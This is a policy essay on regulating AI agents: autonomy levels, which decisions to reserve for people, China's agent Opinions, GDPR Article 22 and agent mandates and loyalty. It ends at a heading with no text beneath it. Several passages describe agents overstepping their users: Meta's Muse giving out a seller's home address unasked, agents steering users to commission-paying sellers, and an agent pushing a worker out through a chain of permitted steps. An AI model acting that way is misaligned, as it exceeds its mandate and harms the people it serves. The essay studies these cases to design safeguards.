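# Rules and public deliberation to keep AI agents from replacing human decision-makers

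## What AI agents do and how people can stop deciding

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with limited human supervision, using other software such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. An agent can buy a home insurance policy as well as explain what it covers, as a chatbot can. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, notes in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that most consumer AI has so far supported people's decisions and left the coordination and follow-through to them. People who use an agent delegate the work of achieving the outcome to it.

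Agents reached the general public in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that sends emails and books travel. The Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) reports that agents had until then been popular with programmers but not widely used. OpenAI followed with "dots", always-on helpers that people can add to ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to Grantham-Philips's *AI Agents' Access to Personal Information Raises Privacy Concerns* (2026). Parvez's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026) reports that both products can access a person's emails, logins and calendar. Muse can also check out at more than a million businesses that accept Link, Stripe's digital wallet. Within weeks of the launch, more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million were using it in some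 way, according to internal figures in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) describes two American insurance marketplaces, The Zebra and Insurify, that now admit customers' own agents. PYMNTS also found that 49% of interested consumers would let an AI assistant handle both routine purchases and large, research-heavy ones, a figure that excludes consumers who were not interested.

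### Principals, mandates and human agency

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The principal gives the agent a mandate, which is authority with a scope, limits and a duration, such as "renew my car insurance this month for under $900". A guardrail is a legal or technical limit on what an agent may do. A principal may write a careless mandate, but a legislator or the company that supplies the agent can set a guardrail that applies whatever the principal asks for. An affected person is someone who is subject to an agent's decisions but did not choose to use it, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer's agent screens.

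Human agency is a person's ability to form their own aims, choose between real options and act on the choice. Engineers and philosophers also speak of the agency of software, which causes some confusion. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists seven capacities that contribute to it: representing one's surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all of this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner has several of these capacities to a small degree. Today's AI agents have them to a much greater degree, but people still set most of the end goals and leave the software to work out sub-goals and plans.

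That division of labour is mostly reassuring for a driverless taxi, because the passenger names the destination and has no view about which lanes the car uses. In other tasks, the means contain most of what the person would care about if asked. An agent told to "find me cheaper home insurance" has a clear goal, but it could meet that goal by dropping the person's flood cover.

### Switching home insurance, step by step

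Suppose a homeowner in the United States tells an agent to switch to cheaper home insurance before their policy renews. The homeowner has decided to switch and to put price first, but has not said how large a deductible (the part of a claim the policyholder pays) they could afford or which personal details the agent may share.

The agent chooses where to search for quotes, but insurers influence that choice, because an agent gets quotes most easily from companies that have opened their systems to it. Plymouth Rock began quoting through ChatGPT in August 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Plymouth Rock Launches ChatGPT for Home Insurance Quotes*), and Kin had opened its quoting to ChatGPT by October (Recamara, 2026, *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents*). The best insurer for this house may never appear in the results, and the homeowner would have no way of noticing.

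Comparing options takes most of the judgement. Insurance Journal's *Insurify Starts App With ChatGPT to Allow Consumers to Shop for Insurance* (2026) describes an app that sets policies side by side and leaves the shopper to weigh price against cover and service. If an agent returns a single policy, it has done the weighing itself, and perhaps not impartially. The CMA warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* that people could end up with products that are more profitable for the seller and less suited to them. One answer is a duty of loyalty, a legal duty to act in the principal's interest and not to profit at their expense.

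To apply, the agent answers the insurer's questions about the roof, the wiring and past claims. These are questions of fact, so the agent should have little to decide unless it lacks an answer. It must then either guess or stop and ask, and whoever built it has largely determined which it does. The insurer also decides at this point whether to offer cover and at what price.

Who chooses to pay depends on the arrangement. When Insurify's app launched in February 2026, it sent shoppers to the company's own site to finalise and buy the cover, so a person still made the purchase. By December another company, Buddy, let agents quote, bind (put the cover into force) and pay in early access, PYMNTS reports. For shops that do not take Link, Stripe issues Muse a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Whether the homeowner has chosen the policy still depends on what they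 saw before they approved it. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, says in *The Future of Agentic AI* that an agent is hard for its user to follow when it compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost at the same moment.

Last, the agent cancels the old policy. The homeowner chose this in general terms by asking for a switch, but the agent chose the date. If it cancels before the new policy is in force, the house is uninsured until the new policy starts. In a CMA worked example summarised by the law firm Ashurst, an agent monitors prices, negotiates, changes providers and buys, and the risks include wrong switching decisions. All of this can happen without a malfunction, because an agent can follow its instruction exactly and still leave the homeowner with a policy they would have turned down.

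### Acting for a person and deciding about a person

The insurers in this story may also be using agents. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) gives handling customer queries and processing refunds as examples of how businesses might use them. The homeowner is a person affected by the old insurer's agent. If that agent refuses to refund the unused months of the cancelled policy, the homeowner cannot narrow its mandate, change its settings or switch it off. The DRCF warns that people may find it difficult to contest this kind of refusal.

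The two relationships need different rules. The mandate can largely protect a principal, through clear terms, spending limits, the right to withdraw authority and a requirement that the agent not secretly work for somebody else. These protections do not cover an affected person, who gave no mandate. Affected people need to know that an agent was involved, to get reasons, to be able to challenge the result and, for some decisions, to have a human decide. A rule-maker who drafts only with the shopper in mind will tend to rely on consent, which the job applicant or refused claimant never gave.

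### Three ways of being replaced

An agent can make decisions without asking its user. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a stranger was standing outside his house late at night. According to Grantham-Philips, Muse had agreed a deal, given the buyer Robb's home address and sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account when the man arrived, all without Robb's knowledge. Meta told Robb that Muse had shared his address because of permissions he granted when he first gave it access to his Marketplace profile. In a sense he had consented, but only to access, and before there was any buyer. Nobody asked him later, when Muse chose whom to tell where he lived. A rule that requires only "the user's permission" would allow this. An agent that acts for one person can also easily wrong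 another, as Muse did when it gave the buyer false information.

People can also approve an action without judging it. Meta's executives told Axios, in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve by reflex, so Muse asks only about more sensitive ones. This explains Meta's design choice but doesn't measure how often people approve by reflex. Still, the worry is common, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough) gives it some support. For example, the homeowner's phone might show "Policy found, saves $140, buy?" without mentioning the higher deductible, and they might tap yes. That formally counts as human approval, a person's consent to a particular action before the agent takes it, and the log would look the same if they had read all forty pages.

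The slowest way people can stop deciding is through habit, as repeated delegation weakens their skill at deciding or their wish to do it. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the CMA expects that sustained delegation may make people less able to detect errors or to notice that an agent's choices have drifted from their own preferences. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Combodied Agents* that doing a task better with AI does not always mean learning more from it. AI can improve a document, for example, while its author understands it less. They cite studies of office work and decision-making that found reduced mental effort and too much reliance on AI. The evidence on consumer agents is thin because few people have used one for long. If the effect is real, though, it undermines the remedies for the other ways people stop deciding. A homeowner who has not read an insurance policy in ten years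 will write a poor mandate for an agent and will have little basis for judging its approval requests.

A serious objection to all this is that delegating is itself a choice, and often a sensible one. Many people never switch insurer because the work is tedious, and the CMA points out that the burden falls hardest on households with the least time and confidence. For them, an agent may lead to a decision that would otherwise never have been made. Ding and colleagues accept that routine, low-risk, reversible tasks may justify almost complete delegation. That seems right, and it means that the number of decisions a person makes by hand is a bad measure of human agency. It is better to ask whether the person set the aim, could have chosen otherwise, and could still take the task back.

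### Five levels of autonomy

There are several arrangements between doing everything oneself and handing everything over to an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the most useful description of them. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement, and it names each level after the user's role. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the insurance switch.

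| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do | Switching insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but takes none uninvited | Plans and directs the whole task | The homeowner shops and asks the agent to explain a clause |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan, divides up the work, takes over at any time | The agent collects quotes; the homeowner compares and applies |
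| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and guidance | Comments, pauses, requests changes; may be unable to take over | The agent asks what deductible is acceptable, then searches again |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies a password, says yes or no | The agent picks a policy and asks permission to buy it |
| 5. Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Reads the activity log; can use an emergency off-switch | The homeowner finds out from the log |

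The step from consultant to approver matters more than it looks, because the agent has already made the selection by the time it asks for approval. It asks a consultant "what do you want from a policy?" but asks an approver "shall I buy this one?" A rule that merely required a human in the process would treat both cases alike, since the agent stops to consult a person in each. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep approval from becoming a rubber stamp, and whether an agent with aims contrary to its user's could gradually talk an inattentive user into approving risky actions.

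Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. The same model with the same tools can run at any of the five levels. If so, a regulator can require a lower level for a given use without waiting for the technology to change, and a company cannot claim that its product is too advanced to require human input. By contrast, *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages that agents advance through as evidence of safety accumulates, from assisted agents to full autonomy with people governing at the level of policy. Requiring evidence is sound, but safety is only one of the reasons for keeping a decision with a person, so even a very reliable agent can be the wrong one to decide.

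A low autonomy level does not protect people from everything. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, lists over-reliance as a risk for people who use agents even at Level 1. The level also doesn't show how much harm a wrong action would do. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a second scale for this, which rises from software that only reasons about the text it is given, through read-only searches and drafts that someone can still amend, to final submissions and payments that are hard to undo. They note that whether an action is reversible depends on the action, not on who approved it. Fetching a quote for the homeowner commits nobody, so an agent might as well do it unsupervised, but the same isn't true of paying or cancelling. A rule should therefore set the level for each step, since one level for the whole errand will be too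 strict for the search or too loose for the payment.

Engineers have long used scales of this kind. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five roles to sort agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. It cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulators can build on such scales. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test each AI agent and certify the highest level at which it may run with a given set of tools. Their test starts with no user involvement and adds more until the agent succeeds. It can show how much help an agent needs, but how much say a person ought to have is a question for rule-makers and the public.

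### The order of work for a rule-maker

It makes sense to begin by choosing the reserved decisions, which the rules allow only a person to make. Until that list exists, nobody knows which of the other rules have to be strict. For decisions that may pass to an agent, the next step is to limit its mandate: what it may spend, sign, disclose and cancel, for how long, and in whose interest. Some of those limits will depend on human approval, or more broadly on human oversight, meaning any arrangement by which a person can understand, correct or stop a system. The rule-maker then has to make sure that this person has the time, information and power to say no. Agents will make mistakes under any rules, so the rule-maker next has to provide for records and decide who answers for an error: the principal, the provider that supplied the agent or the deployer that put it to use.

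Expertise alone will not settle which decisions to reserve for people, or how much inconvenience to accept in order to keep them. Before finalizing the draft, a rule-maker should decide whether and how to put these questions to the public, and make sure that any consultation can change the rules. Workers need their own part in this because their employers usually choose the agents they work with or under. Young people do too, because they may hand over a kind of decision before they have learned to make it. The next step, once the rules are in force, is to check whether people are in fact still deciding.

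## Choosing which decisions only people may make

Every decision reserved for people takes somebody's time and often makes somebody else wait, so the list of such decisions has to be short enough for people to keep to it. The rule "A human should decide anything important" is of little use, because almost any decision is important to someone. Rule-makers need a way to tell which decisions are worth the time and delay.

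### A sorting procedure

The procedure puts each decision into one of three classes: reserved for a person, allowed with human approval, or free. An agent may make free decisions within its mandate without approval.

The first step is to list the decisions, each as a specific verb and object, such as "cancel the homeowner's old policy" rather than "manage insurance". A broad label hides separate choices that may belong in different classes, as the steps of the insurance switch do. The list should also include refusals and omissions, because an agent that lets a renewal date pass has in effect decided that the house will go uninsured.

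Then ask four questions about each decision:

1. Would a mistake be hard to undo?
2. Could a mistake do serious harm?
3. Does the decision refuse or take away something that affects a person's rights or livelihood, such as a benefit, a job, a home or a loan?
4. Does the right answer depend on someone's personal values?

A decision is free if all four answers are no. It is reserved for people if a mistake would be both serious and hard to undo and the answer to question 3 or question 4 is also yes. Every other decision needs approval. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a cautious legislator might set them lower, but they keep trivial decisions off the reserved list. For example, the choice of which film to watch depends entirely on personal values, so an agent should ask, but the law doesn't need to reserve that choice for people.

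Whether a decision is reversible depends partly on how hard it is for the affected person to get it reversed. A claimant who is wrongly refused a benefit can appeal, but the appeal may take months, and the claimant may be unable to pay rent in the meantime. An assessment of harm should consider the worst plausible result for the person least able to bear it, and how often the agent will make the same decision. A mistaken $5 fee does little harm to most account holders, but an agent that charges it to two million accounts wrongly takes $10 million.

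Question 3 covers refusals but not grants because a wrongful refusal harms the applicant, while a wrongful grant usually harms the organisation, which can more easily absorb the loss. California already makes this distinction in health insurance. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 2025, an AI tool may not deny care as medically unnecessary; a doctor or other qualified clinician has to make that decision.

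One can answer question 4 by asking whether two well-informed people in the same position could reasonably choose differently. Two homeowners with identical houses might want different deductibles, and neither would be wrong. An agent may predict such a choice well from a person's past behaviour, but human agency includes forming one's own aims, and a person who never faces the choice has no occasion to change their mind.

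For each reserved decision, the rule should also name the person who must make it. A rule that requires only "a human" would let a hospital administrator choose between two treatments, when that choice belongs to the patient.

### China's three classes of decision

The closest official counterpart to this procedure is China's Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) issued it jointly on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes an English translation. Item 6 of the 38 calls for clear boundaries between decisions only users may make, decisions that need a user's authorisation, and decisions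 an agent may make on its own. Users are to keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and agents must not exceed what the user has authorised.

An agent acting autonomously does not wait for the user, so the user has the final say only if they find out in time to stop or reverse the action. Item 6 therefore implies, though the drafters did not spell this out, that irreversible actions do not belong in the autonomous class. It also implies that a log the user reads a month later does not satisfy the right to know.

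The three bodies did not sort any decisions into the classes. Geopolitechs lists some questions this leaves for product designers, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files, email customers, submit government forms or approve loans. Hong Kong's privacy guidance on agents is looser still. Organisations there decide for themselves how much authority an agent has, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Hong Kong's new guidance on protecting personal data privacy*.

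Item 11 of the Opinions regulates agents by sector. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators will decide where agents may operate, and will apply filing requirements (registration with the authorities), testing and product recalls. The Opinions do not name these sectors, but healthcare, transport, media and public security are likely candidates because Item 3 supports mandatory standards for them. Geopolitechs also expects strict treatment of finance, energy, government services and the courts. For low-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the authorities will rely on companies' self-assessment and reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

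The same authorities want agents to be widely used. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) ties the Opinions to a national target of more than 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027. The Opinions list 19 areas of application, and several involve decisions that the four questions would flag: credit approval, administrative approvals, labour-dispute arbitration, and the review of evidence for courts. For approvals and court work, the Opinions describe agents as assisting but do not specify when assisting becomes deciding.

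Published accounts disagree about whether the Opinions are binding and from what date. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a digest of a Caixin news report, says agents are "barred" from using data dominance or human-like techniques to exploit people, which sounds like an enforceable ban. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, counts the agent rules among three developments of July 2026.

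The wording of the Opinions supports Xinhua's description. They contain no penalties and no start date, and most items instruct public bodies to research, explore, encourage or improve something. The "barred" passage is part of an instruction to speed up work on policies, regulations and ethical standards. In Sinocism's translation, the authorities will "support the formulation" of mandatory standards, so the document does not itself create them. The Opinions are therefore a statement of policy, current since 8 May 2026, and a company cannot be fined under item 6 alone. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development* also records their adoption on that day and no later start. The July date probably comes from separate Chinese measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July.

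They still have influence. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners whom China Policy cites, thinks they are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and the big platforms, which now have rules for pilots and rollout. Wang expects legislation to follow. Until it does, drafters in other countries can borrow China's three classes but will have to work out which decisions belong in each.

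### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Item 6 protects the user of an agent. When a bank's agent refuses somebody a loan, the user is the bank, so the user's right to the final say does not help the applicant. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does protect the applicant. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

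The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, must meet tighter conditions. Article 22 therefore reserves fewer decisions for people than it seems to. For example, a lender with an applicant's explicit consent can let software refuse the loan, and a person need only review the case if the applicant objects. The EU has gone further for platform workers, such as delivery riders, by allowing only a human to dismiss them.

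Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If one employee's click were enough to take a decision outside the article, any company could easily avoid the rule. The European data protection authorities said in guidelines in 2018 that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

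The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a subtler version of the problem in its *SCHUFA* ruling of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

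The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from the agency, which had not "decided", or from the bank, which did not know how the score worked. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has complained.

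After *SCHUFA*, whether a decision counts as automated depends not only on whether a person makes the final decision but also on how far the result follows from the software's earlier output. An employer whose recruiters interview only the applicants an agent ranks highest should expect the same reasoning to apply to the ranking. However, the court did not specify how "strongly" a decision must draw on the output for the ruling to apply. The German judges who referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. A bank that departs from the score in a third of cases cannot be sure whether the ruling covers it.

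In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when they are allowed, keeping the same three grounds. The bigger change is that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. At present, that possibility counts against a company's claim that automation is "necessary". Applicants could still ask for human intervention afterwards. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to any amendment, so the 2016 wording is still the law that drafters should work from.

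### The European advisers' statement

A year after that proposal, two of the Commission's own advisory groups, one made up of its chief scientific advisers and the other concerned with the ethics of science and technology, issued a joint statement on 16 November 2026 warning against weakening existing law. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argue that traditional guardrails are no longer enough and that regulation has to evolve with the technology. They also want the EU to implement and enforce the AI Act and its other digital laws effectively.

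The advisers' main advice on pace is close to the sorting procedure. Lower-risk applications may move ahead faster, while deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. Any one of these traits is enough, so on their view an agent should not be free to take an action that is hard to undo merely because the likely harm is modest. Likewise, a yes to any of the four questions moves a decision into the approval class.

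The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them, and to learn from incidents and near misses. Independent evaluation would let a regulator answer the question about harm without relying only on the provider's own test results, and incident reports are the obvious evidence for moving a decision on the list from one class to another. But the statement is advice that changes no law, and it leaves open which decisions people should keep.

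It also leaves open whose agency the rules should protect. DG Humana, an educational nonprofit in Dallas, asks in its commentary *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) whether the advisers mean the operator, the overseer or the person on whom the system acts. In its hypothetical example, software ranks applicants for housing and gives a one-line reason for each. A clerk in the housing office may move anyone up or down, but has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each. The applicants have no way to speak to the clerk, who cannot see what the ranking left out.

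### Eight decisions sorted

The table applies the four questions to four everyday decisions and four that companies or public bodies make. The answers are debatable, and rule-makers should expect to argue about them.

| Decision | Hard to undo? | Serious harm? | Refuses or takes away? | Depends on values? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual coffee | No | No | No | No | Free |
| Buy a home insurance policy | No, if cancelled early | Yes | No | Yes | Approval |
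| Give a buyer the seller's home address | Yes | Yes | No | No | Approval |
| Choose between two cancer treatments | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Reserved for the patient |
| Grant a benefit to someone who meets every published condition | No | No | No | No | Free |
| Refuse a benefit | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Reserved for an official |
| Freeze a bank account on suspicion of fraud | Not at first | Yes | Yes | No | Hard case |
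| Rank applicants for social housing | Yes, once the homes are let | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard case |

Most people would probably let an AI agent sell a keyboard for them with few or no restrictions. Disclosing the seller's address during the sale is a more serious decision, as Matt Robb found when Meta's agent sent a stranger to his house. A list of decisions that included only "sell household goods" would not have covered that disclosure.

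The two benefit decisions come from the same claim form but fall into different classes. If software pays every claim that meets the published conditions, claimants get their money sooner and officials have more time for doubtful cases. But the office should bear the cost of its mistaken payments. A demand for repayment a year later takes money away from the claimant, so it is a new decision and needs its own line in the table.

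By the thresholds above, an agent should need approval to freeze an account, because a freeze is easy to lift in the first few hours. But a thief can empty the account in the time it takes to find an approver. Whether the agent should need approval depends on how long the freeze lasts. A two-hour hold is an inconvenience for most customers, while a two-week hold can cause missed rent and a bounced wage payment. The bank could let its agent impose a hold of up to 24 hours, tell the customer at once, and leave any extension to a member of staff. The exact limit should depend on evidence about how quickly staff can investigate.

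The housing ranking meets every condition for a reserved decision, yet an official who ranked two hundred households by hand would do it slowly and perhaps inconsistently. Whether a family in an overcrowded flat should go ahead of a disabled person in an unsuitable one is a political question, so elected councillors should set the priorities and publish them. Software can then work out each applicant's position. The official should decide who gets each home and whether anyone is removed from the list. If five homes fall vacant in a week, the official could properly study the twenty households nearest the top, hear from them, and look for circumstances the form did not capture. Some errors further down the list would go unnoticed, so applicants also need a way to challenge their position.

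### When software decides better

The most serious objection to reserving decisions for people is that people often make them badly. Researchers have compared expert judgement with statistical rules since the 1950s, and the experts have mostly done worse. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies on health and human behaviour and found the statistical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Experts often did as well but were substantially better in only a few studies.

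Most people would want to reserve for judges the decision of whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Their simulation suggests that following the algorithm's predictions could cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% with no increase in crime. If that is even half right, leaving bail entirely to judges keeps many people in jail without reducing crime, so reserving a decision for people is not automatically the cautious choice.

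One reply is that these studies compare predictions, and a decision usually involves more than a prediction. An algorithm can estimate the chance that a defendant will fail to return to court, but it cannot establish how high that chance must be before jailing someone is fair. A legislature could therefore reserve the decision for the judge and still require the judge to see the estimate. However, this would lose some of the gains in the bail study, which come from following the predictions, because a judge who is free to overrule them will sometimes do so wrongly.

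Another reply is that software repeats a mistake in every case it handles, while a harsh official affects only the people who come to that desk, and colleagues may notice the difference. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government used automated averaging of people's annual income to claim that welfare recipients had been overpaid. Between 2015 and 2019 it unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The calculation was far cruder than a modern AI agent, so Robodebt is poor evidence of how often agents will err, but it is better evidence of how many people an error can affect when nobody has to look at individual cases.

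People may also value being able to argue with someone who can be persuaded to change the decision, even when the outcome is the same. This is a persuasive reason to have people decide whether someone loses a job or a home. It is a much weaker reason for parking permits, since most applicants would gladly skip the conversation to get an answer the same day.

The objection holds for some reserved decisions. Suppose an office refuses a pension because the applicant is under the qualifying age. The decision involves no value judgment, software can check a date of birth as well as an official can, and requiring a human signature only adds delay. An automatic refusal with a quick human review on request, which is roughly the Article 22 model, would serve the applicant better. Rule-makers should limit this exception to refusals that follow from a single undisputed fact. Evidence that software is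 more accurate should count for less when a decision depends on values, because there is no agreed right answer to measure accuracy against.

### How a list fails

Some lists fail because they cover too much. A city that reserved "all decisions that significantly affect residents" would commit its staff to more work than they could do. The city can check for this by estimating the hours a rule would require before adopting it. If the housing clerk needed ten minutes for each of the two hundred applicants, the morning's list would take more than thirty-three hours. The clerk would have to ignore the rule or approve the names in bulk, and an office that gets used to doing this will probably treat the decisions that matter in the same way. To avoid this, the city would have to hire more people or reserve fewer decisions.

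A list can also fail while everyone obeys it, if an agent reaches a reserved outcome through a series of permitted steps. Suppose a shop reserves dismissal for a manager but lets an agent schedule shifts, score performance and assign locations. The agent gives a slow worker fewer hours, then a store ninety minutes from home, then no hours at all, and the worker resigns. The agent never dismissed the worker, and each step either needed no approval or got a manager's routine approval. The bank's agent could similarly get around its 24-hour limit by placing a new hold on the same account every morning.

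A decision can be split into steps like this without anyone intending it. An agent whose goal is to cut staffing costs may arrive at the sequence because it is allowed to take each step. The steps can also be divided between organisations, as in the *SCHUFA* case, where the credit agency scored the applicant and the bank refused the loan. If several agents are involved, one might collect the information, another rank the candidates and a third send the invitations, making it hard to say which of them rejected an applicant.

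The court looked at what actually determined the outcome, and a drafter can do the same. A rule that "an agent may not dismiss a worker" covers only one act. A better rule would require a manager to decide before any worker loses their job or more than a fifth of their usual hours within three months, whatever the steps involved. These figures are only examples, but such a rule needs some threshold for cumulative effects. For the bank, the rule need only count repeated holds as a single hold. In hiring, most rejected applicants never receive a decision, so the rule should treat leaving someone off a shortlist as a refusal.

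Outcome rules are harder to apply than lists of forbidden acts, because someone has to add up the worker's lost hours across several months and systems, and an employer can dispute what caused them. A rule-maker will probably want both a short list of acts that an agent's software can block and an outcome rule to cover whatever the list misses.

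## Limiting what an agent may do on someone's behalf

Most decisions will never be on a reserved list. In those cases, a person's main protection is the mandate they give the agent. A mandate can set very few limits, as Matt Robb's did when he let Muse sell his keyboard. China's Opinions forbid agents to exceed what the user has authorised, but that helps only users who set some limits.

### The terms of a mandate

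Scope is the list of things the agent may do. It should name actions as well as accounts, because "use my email" covers both finding the renewal letter and writing to the insurer. However, the app's maker decides which permissions a user can grant. If an email service offers only full access, the homeowner has to grant it even if the mandate is narrow.

A spending cap has to limit the total as well as each purchase, since an agent with a $50 limit per purchase can spend $2,000 in forty purchases. It should also count payments the agent commits its user to making later. A phone contract at $30 a month for two years costs $720, but only $30 leaves the account on the day the agent signs it.

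A mandate should also expire, on a set date or when the agent finishes the task. If permission lapsed after each sale, a seller like Robb would have a reason to think again before the next one. But someone who has to renew a dozen permissions every month will soon renew them all without looking.

The principal should be able to revoke the mandate at any time, and the revocation has to reach everyone who relies on the mandate. If the homeowner tells the agent to stop but its card and its login to the insurer's site still work, the agent can keep acting on the homeowner's behalf. Revocation also does not undo purchases the agent has already made.

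An agent may also hand part of its task to another agent. If the homeowner's agent passes the search to a broker's agent, the broker's agent may never receive the homeowner's limits, and it works for the broker. Banning all such handoffs would prevent some useful cooperation, so a mandate can instead require the principal's consent and apply the same limits to any agent that takes over.

All these terms restrict what the agent may do, but even a careful set of limits will leave it several policies to choose from. The homeowner therefore also needs a duty of loyalty, which governs how the agent chooses among the permitted options.

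### What the law requires of human agents

Estate agents, brokers and company directors have long worked under rules like these. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) calls agency law one of the oldest bodies of common law and lists its main duties as loyalty, care and obedience. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of US law, an agent must act for the principal's benefit, keep the principal's confidences, take reasonable care and stay within their authority. They may not take secret payments from the other side, or appoint a subagent without the principal's authority. The principal can end the agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to.

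The rule on secret payments is strict because a client can rarely prove that a payment changed the agent's advice. The law therefore forbids the payment itself. An estate agent who secretly takes money from a buyer and then recommends that buyer's offer to the seller is in breach even if the offer was fair.

These duties do not bind software. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, so Muse owes Robb nothing, and it is unclear whether Meta owes him loyalty. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises a forthcoming article by the law professor Christina Lee, who calls the developers of agents "shadow principals" because they continue to influence an agent after someone else has put it to work. For example, a developer can use instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour shops that share revenue with the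 developer. Lee argues that courts have no clear basis for imposing duties on such developers, and proposes reworking the duty of loyalty to cover them.

### Loyalty when the agent has to guess

An agent with a clear duty still has to work out what the principal wants. The law accepts a human agent's reasonable guess based on what the principal said and was trying to achieve. It is harder to judge whether a software agent's guess was reasonable. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, points out that shoppers weigh price and quality against status, ethics and looks, often inconsistently, and that an agent may have to infer the balance as it goes. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) warns that a plausible but mistaken inference may then be hard to tell apart from favouritism.

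Suppose the homeowner's agent picks a policy that costs $60 more than the cheapest, explaining that the homeowner "seems to value good service". The insurer also pays the agent's provider a commission. The agent may be right about the service, and nobody could tell from this one purchase whether the commission influenced its choice. A regulator could learn more by running the same request thousands of times, varying which insurer pays the commission. If the recommendations follow the commission, the agent is disloyal, whatever reasons it gives. This test is much easier to run on software than on a human broker.

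Deven Desai and Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, also summarised in The Regulatory Review, want developers to build agents that explain their plans before acting, so that users can catch mistakes early. That would help when an agent misunderstands what the user needs, for example by assuming they don't need flood cover. It would help less when commissions influence the agent's choice, because the agent can give a plausible reason that had no effect on that choice. A ban on undisclosed payments from sellers, like the one for human agents, would remove the incentive without requiring anyone to prove that a payment influenced the agent's choice.

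### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

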